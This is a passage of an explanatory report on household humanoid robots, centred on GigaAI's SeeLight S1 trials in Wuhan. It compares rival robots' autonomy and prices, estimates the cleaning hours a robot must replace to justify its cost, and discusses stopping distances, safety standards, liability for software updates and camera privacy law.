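Gatsby, a second San Francisco company, makes a bolder offer of a home clean by a humanoid robot for a flat $150. Its founder, Frishberg, writes on a personal website that the service is live. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* describes a visit in which a full-size humanoid worked in a customer's apartment for about three hours with no human cleaner present. Gatsby has said that harder parts of a job can be handled in another way, most likely by a person working remotely. The company picked the customer at random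 from its waiting list, but a single visit that it arranged is weak evidence, and there is no record of how clean the apartment was afterwards.

### NEO, Figure and a T-shirt folder

The best-known robot for sale to households is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. When NEO launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it had done none of the tasks in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test autonomously. For complicated chores such as vacuuming, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset would control the robot and see through its cameras. In *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, the robotics researcher Sandoval mentioned a later software update that 1X said would reduce human involvement, but still thought that convincing commercial products were years away.

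In July 2026, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X's NEO robot was due in American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would control it at first. 1X had just shown new hands for it, with artificial tendons, touch sensors and enough water resistance for wet jobs. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) was impressed by the hands but thought NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

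On 15 October, TIME included NEO in its list of the year's best inventions (*1X Neo*, 2026). Ten days later, a year after NEO's launch, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that the robot was on sale but still worked under the control of an operator in a headset. Nobody outside 1X knows how many homes have a NEO, and the company has published no figure for how much of the housework the robot does by itself.

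Better hands may not be what home robots need most. Physical Intelligence's robots spread peanut butter with simple grippers and no force sensing, judging the pressure by watching the bread squash. The historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived with a humanoid robot for a year, and it wrecked the dishes, as Alvy (2026) reports in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*. Dishes are easier to damage than bread, so a sense of touch might have saved some of them.

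How Figure's robots perform in customers' homes is unknown, though the American company is among the most highly valued in the industry. TIME's *The robot in your kitchen*, a feature based on visits to the company, concluded that the Figure 03 humanoid would not be ready for home use at release. Figure has since shown its newer Helix 02 model working with a dishwasher, but a maker's demonstration is weaker evidence than even a single unannounced visit.

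The clearest case of a robot working autonomously in an outsider's home is a T-shirt folder that the start-up 7X Robotics installed in a journalist's basement for a few days in the summer of 2025. Stern, in *Lessons from a Laundry-Folding Robot*, describes two arms that cost about $2,000 each, some cheap webcams, a work table and a gaming laptop that ran the model. The robot picked a shirt out of a basket, dropped it on the table, flattened it and folded it. Each shirt took two to three minutes, most of it spent on flattening.

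The robot had never been in Stern's home, and Stern did not work for the company, so this was a better test of generalisation than the S1's breakfast task in rooms where it had practised. It was also much easier, because the table and cameras came with the robot and only the shirts and the light were unfamiliar. The robot could not sort socks, and Stern does not give a success rate. Sunday's test of Memo in 20 new homes is the larger study of the same kind of work, though the company ran it itself.

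### Performers or workers?

The most quoted sceptical claim about Chinese humanoids is that most are "still performative rather than functional". It comes from the Fortune headline of an Associated Press report, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). This is the judgment of Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America who studies Chinese technology, not the result of a count by Associated Press. In the article, it covers most humanoid robots, wherever they were made. Like the Global Times headline, the Fortune headline presents one expert's general remark as if it were a finding.

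The sales figures only partly support Sacks. Chan cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that China's humanoid orders in 2025 came to more than 2 billion yuan, many of them from state-owned enterprises that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. IDC places more than 90% of the world's humanoids in industrial settings, which suggests more practical use, although a robot in a factory isn't necessarily doing useful work. Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments in 2025 and IDC counted 18,000, probably because they define a humanoid differently. Neither count shows how many of the robots do a job that someone would otherwise have to do.

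Sacks's other point, which matters more for Wuhan, is that humanoids depend on highly structured surroundings and that people will not be comfortable for a long time with having them care for children or older relatives at home. Yang Ning, a customer in Beijing, made a similar but milder complaint to Chan. Yang had tried a cleaning service that sounds like X Square's, since a human cleaner came too. Yang found it "amazing" to watch the robot sort shoes, but said it was not very efficient and was too big to move around easily in a small home. GigaAI has tried to address the size problem by giving the S2 a smaller base.

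Wai-keung Fung, who lectures in robotics at Cardiff Metropolitan University, proposes laundry as a test for robots. In *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box*, Fung writes that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to the washing machine to ironing the clean clothes. Each basket is different, and a shirt may be inside out or tangled up with a towel. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Fung acknowledges that running demands balance and coordination, but the track is predictable and the finish line is fixed.

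Holson would agree about the sprinting but only partly about the laundry. Holson left ordinary folding out of the challenge because it happens to suit current methods. A pile of shirts gives the robot many chances to correct itself, the job needs little force, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. A robot that folds well may therefore do other chores badly. Stern's experience supports Holson, since two cheap arms could fold T-shirts in 2025 but not sort socks. Fung's test still works if it covers everything from the basket to the wardrobe, including deciding which clothes would shrink. Few demonstrations cover that much, and the S1's demonstration in June began at the dryer.

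Fung also suggests asking of any home robot whether it can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can notice a mistake and recover without help, and how long it can work before someone has to step in. Companies seldom answer the last question. One exception is Weave's laundry robot, which ran a Physical Intelligence model and worked autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, the S1 would need someone's attention for about 38 minutes of its claimed eight-hour working day. Weave's robot also had an easier job than the S1, because it did one kind of work in a commercial laundry. Another Physical Intelligence customer, which packs orders, still employs a remote team to intervene, according to a testimonial that Physical Intelligence published.

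The optimists and the sceptics are mostly describing different things. With nine hours of recordings, a robot can now learn a task that experts thought was years away, which is real progress. But it learns the task with particular objects in a particular place, and even there it may succeed only half the time. In strangers' homes, companies have so far relied on an operator, sent an engineer along or kept to a single chore. GigaAI has not yet had to make that choice in public with the S1. There is no published figure for the S1 comparable to the 52% from Holson's tasks or the 92% from Weave's laundry, so it can't be ranked against the American robots. GigaAI may well have placed more machines than Tau.

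The table compares the S1 with four other robots. "Published results" means a success rate or a count of interventions in homes.

| Robot | Autonomy | Tasks | Homes reached | Price | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeLight S1 (GigaAI) | Reportedly works independently; interventions unknown | Seven subtasks in June 2026 | 100 robots placed; number in occupied homes unknown | Unknown; family trial places are free | None; Shen and Du report one breakfast in under eight minutes |
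| X Square's cleaning robot | Finds its own work, with an engineer present; interventions unknown | Tidying, folding, taking out rubbish | About 200 households by June 2026 | 148 or 149 yuan a visit, human cleaner included | None; journalists' timings only |
| Tau's humanoid | Remote operator for each robot; share of autonomous work unknown | Vacuuming, mopping, wiping, clearing clutter | More than 50 by September 2026 | $60 for a weekly visit, $100 for a single one | None; one magazine's test |
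| 1X NEO | Operator in a headset; share of autonomous work unknown | General chores; which ones it can do alone is unknown | Unknown | $20,000, or $499 a month | None known |
| Figure 03 | Unknown in customers' homes | Unknown in customers' homes | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

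## What would the robot have to cost, and how much work would it have to do?

GigaAI has not announced a price for the S1. China Daily reported that the company's own survey found the public would accept a price of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $14,800), but did not say how many people responded or what they thought the robot could do. Shang Dengke, the project manager, said the robots were still too expensive for ordinary families.

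### From hardware cost to shop price

The most specific price in circulation, about $15,000, is probably a hardware cost target mistaken for a shop price. The humanoid.guide summary of the Fast Company article says GigaAI expects the S1 to be in shops at that price in June 2027. *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (Abdullahi, 2026) gives the same month and almost the same amount, but as a target for hardware cost. Zhu Zheng had told the Wuhan newspaper Changjiang Daily that GigaAI hoped to bring this cost below 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), roughly half the current level. tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots* also describes a hardware target, and neither article mentions a date for shop sales.

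The summary also differs from these two articles in placing the first 100 robots in "employees' homes", which sounds like the homes of GigaAI's own staff. The articles describe housing for employees in high-tech industries, so the first users may include people who don't work for GigaAI. That would make their experience a better guide for buyers.

A shop price also has to cover assembly, software, delivery, warranty repairs and profit. *The Floor*, from the newsletter chinaaidispatch, puts the parts of Unitree's G1 humanoid at 41,600 yuan and its selling price at 85,000. At the same ratio, an S1 with 100,000 yuan of hardware would sell for about 200,000 yuan, twice the highest price that people in GigaAI's survey found acceptable. One newsletter's estimate for a different robot is weak evidence, and GigaAI could choose to sell at a loss to win customers. But meeting the June 2027 target would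 not by itself bring the S1's price into the acceptable range.

The target looks achievable. Zhao Tongyang, chief executive of the Shenzhen robot maker EngineAI, says a general-purpose humanoid for practical work now costs less than 100,000 yuan, down from more than a million three years ago (TechNode, 2026). Zhao sells such robots, so his estimate is not neutral.

One American robot is already priced within the survey's range. Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, has announced a wheeled, two-armed model called Isaac 1 for $7,999 (about 54,000 yuan), according to 网易's *54000 元，买一个会叠衣服的机器人，值吗？* (2026). The robot picks up clutter, folds clothes and makes beds, and remote staff help when it gets stuck.

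### How many hours of cleaning would pay for it?

One way to judge the robot's price is by how much human cleaning the same money would buy. X Square's cleaning visits cost 149 yuan for three hours, or about 50 yuan an hour. Lim (2026), in *I hired a humanoid robot to help clean my home*, found that the price was the same with or without the robot, so 50 yuan an hour is a fair figure for an ordinary cleaner on that platform. That figure is for Beijing and Shenzhen, and cleaners in Wuhan may well charge less.

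The number of cleaner-hours the robot must replace each week is:

hours per week = price ÷ (years of use × 52 × hourly rate)

A robot that costs 100,000 yuan and lasts five years costs 20,000 yuan a year. That would pay for 400 hours of cleaning, or nearly 8 hours a week. The table varies the price and the lifetime. The last row uses the shop price estimated from the G1's ratio.

| Price | Three years of use | Five years | Eight years |
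|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 yuan | 6.4 hours a week | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 yuan | 12.8 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 200,000 yuan | 25.6 | 15.4 | 9.6 |

Repairs would add to this. If they cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, a 100,000-yuan robot with a five-year life would have to replace 11.5 hours a week. Electricity would add little, since even 3 kilowatt-hours a day at 0.6 yuan each would cost about 650 yuan a year, the price of 13 hours of cleaning. If a Wuhan cleaner charged 40 yuan an hour, all the figures in the table would rise by a quarter.

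Because labour costs differ, the same robot could be worth buying in one country and not in another. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, or about 135,000 yuan. To cover that cost over five years, it would have to replace more than 10 hours of cleaning a week at the Chinese rate, but only about 2 where a cleaner charges $40 an hour.

These hours measure a cleaner's work, and a robot may take much longer to do the same work. Lim watched X Square's robot fold four garments. The trousers and cardigan took nearly nine minutes each and the two blouses half as long each, about 27 minutes in all. A person who folds a garment in 30 seconds would need two minutes. If the S1 worked at the pace Lim saw for eight hours every day, it would do about 4 cleaner-hours of work a week. That would just pay for a 50,000-yuan robot over five years, but the robot would have to fold about 500 garments a week.

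For most families, then, the limit is how much work the robot can do. Suppose a household spends 35 minutes a day heating food, clearing the table and washing up, and an hour a week folding clothes. That comes to about 5 hours a week, which would justify paying 50,000 yuan for a robot that does all of it, but not 100,000. To reach 8 hours, the S1 would also need to do chores shown in its promotional video, such as making beds and cleaning the toilet. Each new chore it does reliably would raise the price a family could justify.

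The comparison with a cleaner leaves out the robot's constant availability. A family may pay extra for help that can clear away breakfast every morning, which a cleaner who comes for three hours on a Thursday can't do. But the robot may not replace the cleaner. During Lim's visit the human cleaner, Aunty Tan, washed the dishes, scrubbed the toilet, mopped the floor and finished the laundry. A family that owned X Square's robot would still have to do most of that or pay someone to do it. The calculation also assumes that nobody has to watch the robot, and supervision can cancel out the time it saves.

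### What the applicants want

Some of the people who wrote to GigaAI hoping to join the trials want more than a cheaper cleaner. The working mother who hoped for more time with her children also looks after elderly parents. A robot that took over the dishes would not care for her parents, but it would free some of her time, which may be worth far more to her than 50 yuan an hour.

A phone or smart speaker can already provide the medication reminders and conversation that the couple aged 75 wanted, for a small fraction of the robot's price. They would be paying 50,000 yuan or more for the physical help. In June the S1 could heat food, but cooking from raw ingredients was not among its four named subtasks. The couple also need help every day, and they are unlikely to want to restart a robot or free it when it gets stuck.

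The owner of two dogs and two cats was curious whether robots could make life more convenient. The S1 could not yet clean up after pets, so the chore most useful to this household might not be available at first.

More than 2,000 messages show interest in a free trial, but they are little evidence of what people would pay. Residents interviewed at random asked whether the robot would be useful and good value. They wanted it to improve their lives and not just be a passing novelty. X Square's customers don't show what people would pay either, because the company has never charged them extra for the robot.

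### What else a buyer would need

The five-year lifetime in the example is an assumption, because GigaAI has not published one for the S1. Charging once a day for five years would put the battery through more than 1,800 cycles, so the owner might have to replace it. Arms and cables wear out too. During a three-hour visit to Lim's flat, an engineer twice fixed a wire that had come loose on the robot's arm. The engineer also helped the robot over a raised threshold at the door, adjusted its internet connection and removed a rubbish bag that it could not pull out of the bin. An owner would have to do all this alone or wait for a technician. One repair visit a month at 300 yuan, an invented but modest fee, would cost 3,600 yuan a year, as much as 72 hours of cleaning.

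Software updates matter more for a robot than for a washing machine, because the buyer is partly paying for skills the robot will learn later. Those updates depend on the maker staying in business. GigaAI has plenty of money for now, but the consultant Georg Stieler told Lim that investors might become sceptical if the sector's technology does not improve quickly.

Setup without an engineer is partly solved. The S1 can map a new home by itself, including where the cupboards are, but the map doesn't show how to open them. The June demonstration came after weeks of on-site training, which GigaAI could not repeat in thousands of flats.

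The robot also has to fit in the home. Guo Renjie, chief executive of the robot maker Zeroth, says home robots need special dimensions and small joints to keep their weight down, according to tech360.tv. The announced S2 has a smaller base, which would help it fit, and a longer battery life, which would mean fewer charges and perhaps slower wear. None of the announced hardware changes addresses repair visits or training in a new home. The smaller base could also make thresholds harder to cross if its wheels are smaller too.

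### Selling, renting or charging by the visit

Falling costs are a reason not to buy early. If GigaAI halves its hardware cost by June 2027, anyone who bought an S1 in 2026 could see a much cheaper one on sale a year later. Renting leaves the maker with the risk of a price drop, and with the risk that the robot breaks or never learns the promised chores.

NEO costs $20,000 or $499 a month, so buying it becomes cheaper than subscribing after 40 months, not counting repairs. Weave sold Isaac 0, the stationary laundry folder that preceded Isaac 1, for $249 a month or for $3,999 upfront plus $49 a month, so buying it becomes cheaper after 20 months. Because buyers also pay a monthly fee, Weave has continuing income to put toward software and staff.

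The cost of remote help depends on how often the robot needs it. 网易 describes a Weave specialist taking over Isaac 1 for 5 to 10 seconds to correct a movement. If a robot needed ten seconds of help every ten minutes, one employee could in theory look after 60 robots, though fewer in practice because some would get stuck at the same time. Tau, by contrast, needs an operator for each robot. Without a count of the S1's interventions, nobody outside GigaAI can estimate the cost of renting one out.

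When a company charges by the visit, customers don't have to buy, store or repair the robot, and several homes can share its cost. If ten households shared a 100,000-yuan machine for five years, it would have to replace less than an hour of cleaning a week in each home. But someone has to move a 1.6-metre robot from door to door, and a visiting robot can't make breakfast every day. Gatsby is betting that robot labour will soon be cheaper than human cleaners, according to The Rundown Robotics' *This app sends a humanoid to clean your home*. X Square's service is far from that point, since the company in effect pays for the robot and the engineer.

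GigaAI does not seem to have chosen a business model. Huang Quanzhou of the Innovation Center told China Daily that the family trials would help to explore one that covers maintenance and after-sales service. Yicai Global reported in June that mass delivery of the S1 was due to begin in the third quarter, but GigaAI did not disclose what the first buyers were paying. In August, 今日热点网 reported that the company was considering showrooms in Red Star Macalline's furniture malls, which would suit retail sales.

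### When might ordinary families buy one?

The forecasts below all date from May or June 2026.

| Who | Forecast | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Zheng, GigaAI | Major advances in selling home robots and in their abilities by 2028 | Better models and cheaper hardware |
| Shang Dengke, GigaAI | Robots that do housework enter ordinary families in 3 to 5 years | Mass production, Chinese-made core parts, better hardware and software |
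| Huang Quanzhou, Innovation Center | More common in high-end housing and elderly care institutions in 1 to 3 years; increasingly in ordinary homes over five years and beyond | Mass production and technical progress |
| Georg Stieler, consultant | At least a decade until robots reliably do most chores without supervision | Enough real-world training data |

Zhu, Shang and Huang all work for organisations that developed the S1. Stieler does not make robots but consults on robotics, and so is not entirely outside the industry. The academics who spoke to AFP are further removed. AFP reported that experts agreed broad adoption was a long way off, but it gave no date. Christoforos Mavrogiannis said that robots still lacked good enough hands and the ability to control them autonomously. The bluntest sceptic is the designer Mark Rolston. Abdullahi reports that he told Fast Company a household humanoid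 "won't get anything done" and would mainly be something for rich people to show off.

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different events. Wealthy families could buy robots by 2029 that still need supervision, and then both Huang and Stieler would be right. UBTECH's orders for its companion robot suggest that some customers will pay more than the price range in GigaAI's survey for a robot that does no housework. Care institutions are also a plausible early market, since a robot there could work more hours a day and staff would be nearby when it failed.

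Shang's forecast is harder to reconcile with Stieler's. Shang was asked when such robots would be as common in ordinary families as cars, and few such families would spend 100,000 yuan on a robot they had to watch. Mass production can lower the price, but it improves reliability only by putting more robots in homes to collect data. Holson's estimate of at least six years falls between the two.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 302.3 million humanoids in China by 2050, which China Daily also cites, covers factories and shops as well as homes, so it is little help in predicting when a family in Wuhan might buy one. GigaAI's own short-term forecasts have not been very accurate so far. There was no sign of the family trials or the S2 by early December.

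## Could the robot be left alone with children, older people and pets?

The public evidence so far suggests that the robot could not be left alone with children, older people or pets. GigaAI announced free trials that give preference to homes with them, where an unseen mistake can do the most harm. Yang Jianfei of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told AFP that home robots still need someone nearby who can trigger an emergency stop. That weakens the case for owning one, because a slow robot saves a family time only if nobody has to watch it.

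### What could go wrong

Most legged robots have to keep adjusting their balance, so cutting the power can make them fall, possibly onto someone. The S1 has wheels, so it can stop and stay upright. But wheels can run over fingers and tails, catch on a threshold or roll off the top of a staircase, and a tall robot holding something heavy at arm's length can still tip over.

Stopping is the obvious response to danger, but it does not always help.

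| Hazard | Example | Effect of a sudden stop |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | An outstretched arm hits a toddler's head | Helps if it comes early enough |
| Pinching | A finger is caught between the gripper and a cupboard door | Limits the force but may leave the finger trapped |
| Hot food | Soup spills on someone sitting at the table | May spill more |
| Knives | The robot leaves a knife within a child's reach | None, because the robot has already let go |
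| Dropped objects | A glass breaks where a dog walks | None |
| Blocked exit | The robot stands in a narrow corridor during a fire | Causes the problem |
| Tipping | A wheel catches while an arm is raised | May make it worse |

The knife is a realistic example because, according to humanoid.guide, GigaAI's demonstration videos show the robot chopping vegetables and frying eggs. However, neither job was among the four subtasks that the company's staff named in June.

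A nudge that most adults would hardly notice could knock over a 75-year-old with poor balance. A cat will not follow safety instructions.

### How far does the robot travel before it stops?

Designers usually combine several protections. When cameras, laser scanners or other distance sensors detect a person, the robot slows down or changes course. Limits on speed and force reduce the harm if it touches someone anyway. An emergency stop lets a person override everything else. A physical button is safer than a spoken "stop", because some of the home robots shown in Shanghai in July did not respond promptly to speech in a noisy hall.

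The distance a robot needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

At 0.5 metres per second, the recommended maximum near people in China's new national standards for humanoids, the robot would need about 0.28 metres to stop. It would cover 0.15 metres before braking and 0.125 metres while braking. This assumes that it takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, as GigaAI has published neither figure. At 1 metre per second it would need 0.8 metres, nearly three times as far.

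That is short enough for someone standing still, but children run. The robot takes 0.8 seconds to stop, and a toddler running at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. Allowing for the robot's own movement, it has to detect the child almost 1.5 metres away to avoid a collision. If the child comes round a door only a metre from the robot, they collide after about half a second, while the robot is still moving at 0.3 metres per second. Even an instant stop could not prevent that collision, because most of the speed comes from the child, so soft edges and arms that give way would matter more than faster braking.

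The reaction time depends on which part of the robot triggers the stop. The robots that Black and colleagues tested finished a half-second chunk of movements, then waited about a tenth of a second for the next. If the S1 worked the same way, its reaction time could reach 0.6 seconds and its stopping distance 0.43 metres. A separate, simpler controller with its own sensors could react sooner, and would keep working if the main model made a mistake.

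Braking harder would shorten the distance, but 1 metre per second squared is close to the limit for carrying a nearly full mug without spilling. Hard braking can also tip a tall robot forward. The maximum braking rate before it tips is proportional to the distance from its centre of mass to its front wheels, divided by the height of its centre of mass. If the planned S2's base is about a quarter shorter, as its smaller volume suggests, that maximum also falls by about a quarter unless the designers lower the centre of mass. The larger battery could help if it sits near the floor.

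### GigaAI's safety claim

Reports of GigaAI's claim differ on what makes the S1 stop. According to Gizmochina (2026), the robot has a compliant control mechanism that stops it immediately if it accidentally touches a person or pet. humanoid.guide also describes a stop on contact. But News Times' *Meet China's new humanoid robot*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes a system that stops the robot when children or animals come too close.

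The difference matters because a robot that stops only on contact will hit a child before it stops. The contact version is more likely to be accurate. In robotics, "compliant" normally describes arms that yield when pushed, which softens contact but does not prevent it. The S1 may also have sensors that detect people at a distance, since it needs to sense obstacles to drive. If so, GigaAI has not published the distance at which they make it stop, or how often they miss a small child or a cat behind the base.

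No outsider is known to have tested either version. 武 did not report that anyone stepped in front of the robot. Stuff's *Chinese robots to be deployed in households* (2026) noted that GigaAI gives no figures for the robot's strength or weight, so nobody outside the company can estimate how hard it would hit. If we guess that it weighs 80 kilograms, it would carry 10 joules of energy at 0.5 metres per second, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of flour dropped from one metre. If it pressed a person against a wall, the danger would depend instead on how hard the motors kept pushing.

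### Which safety standards apply?

Yang also told AFP that there were no recognised industry-wide safety standards yet. This is too sweeping if taken literally. Since 2014, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has had a standard, ISO 13482, for robots that help people in daily life, and China adopted it as a voluntary national standard in 2018. But Yang is right that no established standard fully covers a robot that runs on a large learned model and does many different chores.

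The 2014 edition covers significant hazards for each type of personal care robot. It deals mainly with harm to people, but also covers domestic animals and property where appropriate (ISO, 2014). It applies to intended use and to use the maker could reasonably foresee, which surely includes a child climbing on the robot.

The revised standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026. Under an earlier draft from 2024, a manufacturer first tries to design out most hazards, then adds safeguards, then warns the user, and checks that the measures work. That draft sets requirements for stopping, speed, force, stability and object sensing, and gives an example of how to test braking distance. It treats instability during travel, while carrying a load and after a collision as separate problems. One clause covers moving a robot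 in an emergency, which is relevant to the blocked corridor.

The scope of the 2024 draft is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions domestic animals, although GigaAI wants to place robots with pet owners. The draft also does not apply to robots made before the new edition appears. If the published version keeps that rule, it will not cover the first hundred S1s. A footnote requires designers who use certain older data, including figures on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, to consider whether the data suit older people and children.

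China's market regulator announced the country's first six national standards for humanoid robots on 15 October 2026, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). They are voluntary and take effect on 1 April 2027, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). Five set technical requirements covering general matters, perception, decision-making, movement and handling objects. The sixth is for a simulated test platform where different companies' robots can be tested in the same scenes.

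北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) calls the limit of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, a safety red line. However, the limit is a recommendation in a voluntary standard. Most of the other published figures concern competence. A robot should pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time and fragile or easily deformed ones at least 85% of the time, and should preferably be able to move loads of 15 kilograms or more. E Lei, of the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led the drafting of the section on movement, says these are minimum levels. A robot could meet them and still fail to grasp about one fragile object in seven, and some of those failures would leave broken glass on the floor.

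The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ones on safety and ethics, and consulted the public on the plan from 25 August to 23 September, according to 新华网's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026). The plan follows a broader framework that a committee under the ministry released in February. At about that time, a national standard on the trustworthiness of robots run by AI was still being drafted, and another on grading their intelligence had been cancelled, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. A family joining a trial in 2026 would therefore have had few specific rules to rely on.

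### Who pays if a robot changes after sale?

China's Civil Code makes a manufacturer liable for harm that a defective product causes, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The victim can claim from either the manufacturer or the seller. Under the Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, a defect is an unreasonable danger to people or property, or a failure to meet a national or industry standard that protects them. A family would still have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

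The same law lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. This rule is harder to apply to a robot that changes after sale. Suppose GigaAI sends out a new model six months after a family buys an S1, and the robot begins leaving pans with their handles over the edge of the cooker. The company could argue that the robot was safe when sold. The family could reply that each update is a new release, for which the company is responsible. The Civil Code also requires manufacturers to stop sales, issue warnings or recall products when they discover a defect later, and makes them liable for further harm if they act too slowly. But neither law states when a product that keeps changing counts as having gone into circulation.

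GigaAI's staff retrain the S1, so the company chooses each change and can test it before release. Responsibility may therefore be easier to assign than Ye Yun's claim that the robot keeps learning suggests. It would be less clear if every robot learned separately from its own family. One robot might then copy a grandfather's habit of leaving the knives out, and the manufacturer would never have tested that version.

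Safety testing has a similar problem, because a test result applies to the software that the robot was running at the time. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by keeping the emergency stop and the speed and force limits in a part that updates to the main model cannot alter. That works for collisions, but it doesn't prevent the robot from leaving a knife within reach, which depends on the main model. Each significant update would therefore need fresh checks. The 2024 ISO draft has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, and ISO has published guidance on how autonomy affects risk assessment, with worked examples for household "servant" robots.

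It would also help to know which software a robot was running when something went wrong. A platform launched in Beijing in June can give each humanoid a unique identity that lasts from development to recycling, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). This identity would help settle disputes only if the robot's record included every software update.

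A robot can cause harm by failing to act. *给“机器人进家”多点耐心* (2026), a commentary in the overseas edition of People's Daily, raises the question of who is responsible if an older person falls and the robot raises no alarm, or misjudges the situation and delays help. It urges companies to obtain informed consent from relatives or guardians, and to provide a one-button shutdown and a way for people to take over. The law does not require these measures. None of the June reports on the S1 mentions insurance or who would pay for an injury during the free trials.

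### What the cameras record

To do chores, a robot like the S1 needs a map of the rooms, spoken orders and images of almost everything it works near. Its cameras could also record faces, letters, computer screens and packets of medicine. Over several weeks, the recordings could reveal when the flat is empty.

Ye told China Daily that GigaAI would use the data it collects with users' consent only for product research and optimisation. In August the company added, in publicity carried by 今日热点网, that it strictly follows the rules on data security and personal information. But "product research" could include training every later model the company makes, and GigaAI has not said publicly whether images leave the home, how long it keeps them or who can watch them. Valeria Alessandra Macalupu Chira of Queensland University of Technology raised the same questions with AFP about home robots in general.

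According to 梁, X Square fully masks the raw data, starts the robot only after the customer agrees, and shares nothing with third parties. A customer can easily check the second promise by watching whether the robot is on, but the others require an outside audit. Full masking is also difficult, because a person whose face is blurred can still be identified from a recognisable living room linked to a booking with an address.

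Under China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company needs more than a signature from the person who applied for the robot. Where it relies on consent, each person whose data it handles must give that consent voluntarily and with full knowledge, and must be able to withdraw it easily. Sensitive information includes facial recognition data, health details, which medication reminders would involve, and any personal information about children under 14. To handle it, a company needs a specific purpose, a real necessity, strict protection and separate consent for this use. For a child under 14, a parent or guardian must consent.

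Guests are the hardest case because a host cannot normally consent for a visiting friend or the friend's child. The law exempts people who handle information for their own family affairs, so a family that keeps its robot's images at home faces little legal risk. The exemption does not cover GigaAI if it collects those images for training. The company could add a guest mode that records nothing, or have the robot remove people from images before storing them, but it has announced neither.

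Withdrawing consent is also less effective if, as in Tau's case, the company cannot remove the data from a model it has already trained. If deletion is technically difficult, Chinese law allows the company only to store and protect the information, but it is unclear how this rule applies to a trained model.

According to 人民日报海外版's *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (2026), Liu Shaoshan, who heads embodied AI research at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, proposes that robots process images locally wherever possible, collect only what a task requires, and protect the data with encryption, access controls and audits. The first two proposals conflict with what GigaAI wants from the trials, because a robot that sends nothing back cannot help train the next model.

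### Do the companies need data from homes?

The companies have a good argument for testing robots in real homes. According to 梁, a robot's failures there can show whether it needs a new sensor, a different arm or better training. Mavrogiannis, who does not work for either company, agreed that putting a robot out in the world is much more informative than keeping it in a laboratory. Simulation is cheaper, but 人民日报海外版 notes that it is a poor substitute for physical contact, especially with soft objects.

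The data don't have to come from families at this stage. Huang Qingqiu, technology chief of the robotics company 墨奇智能, told a conference in November that developers should build up robots' abilities in hotels and serviced apartments before moving into homes. Another company, 芝诺, is starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities. Even GigaAI, in its publicity in 今日热点网, says furniture malls have particular advantages for data variety and security. Hotel rooms have beds to make and towels to fold, and a robot could work while the guests are out.

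Developers can't use hotels to teach a robot where a family keeps its cups or what its toddler tends to do. For that, they will eventually need families who agree to be recorded. But they can test without a family whether the robot stops in time. GigaAI could send a child-sized dummy round a door at running speed a few hundred times and publish how often the robot hit it.
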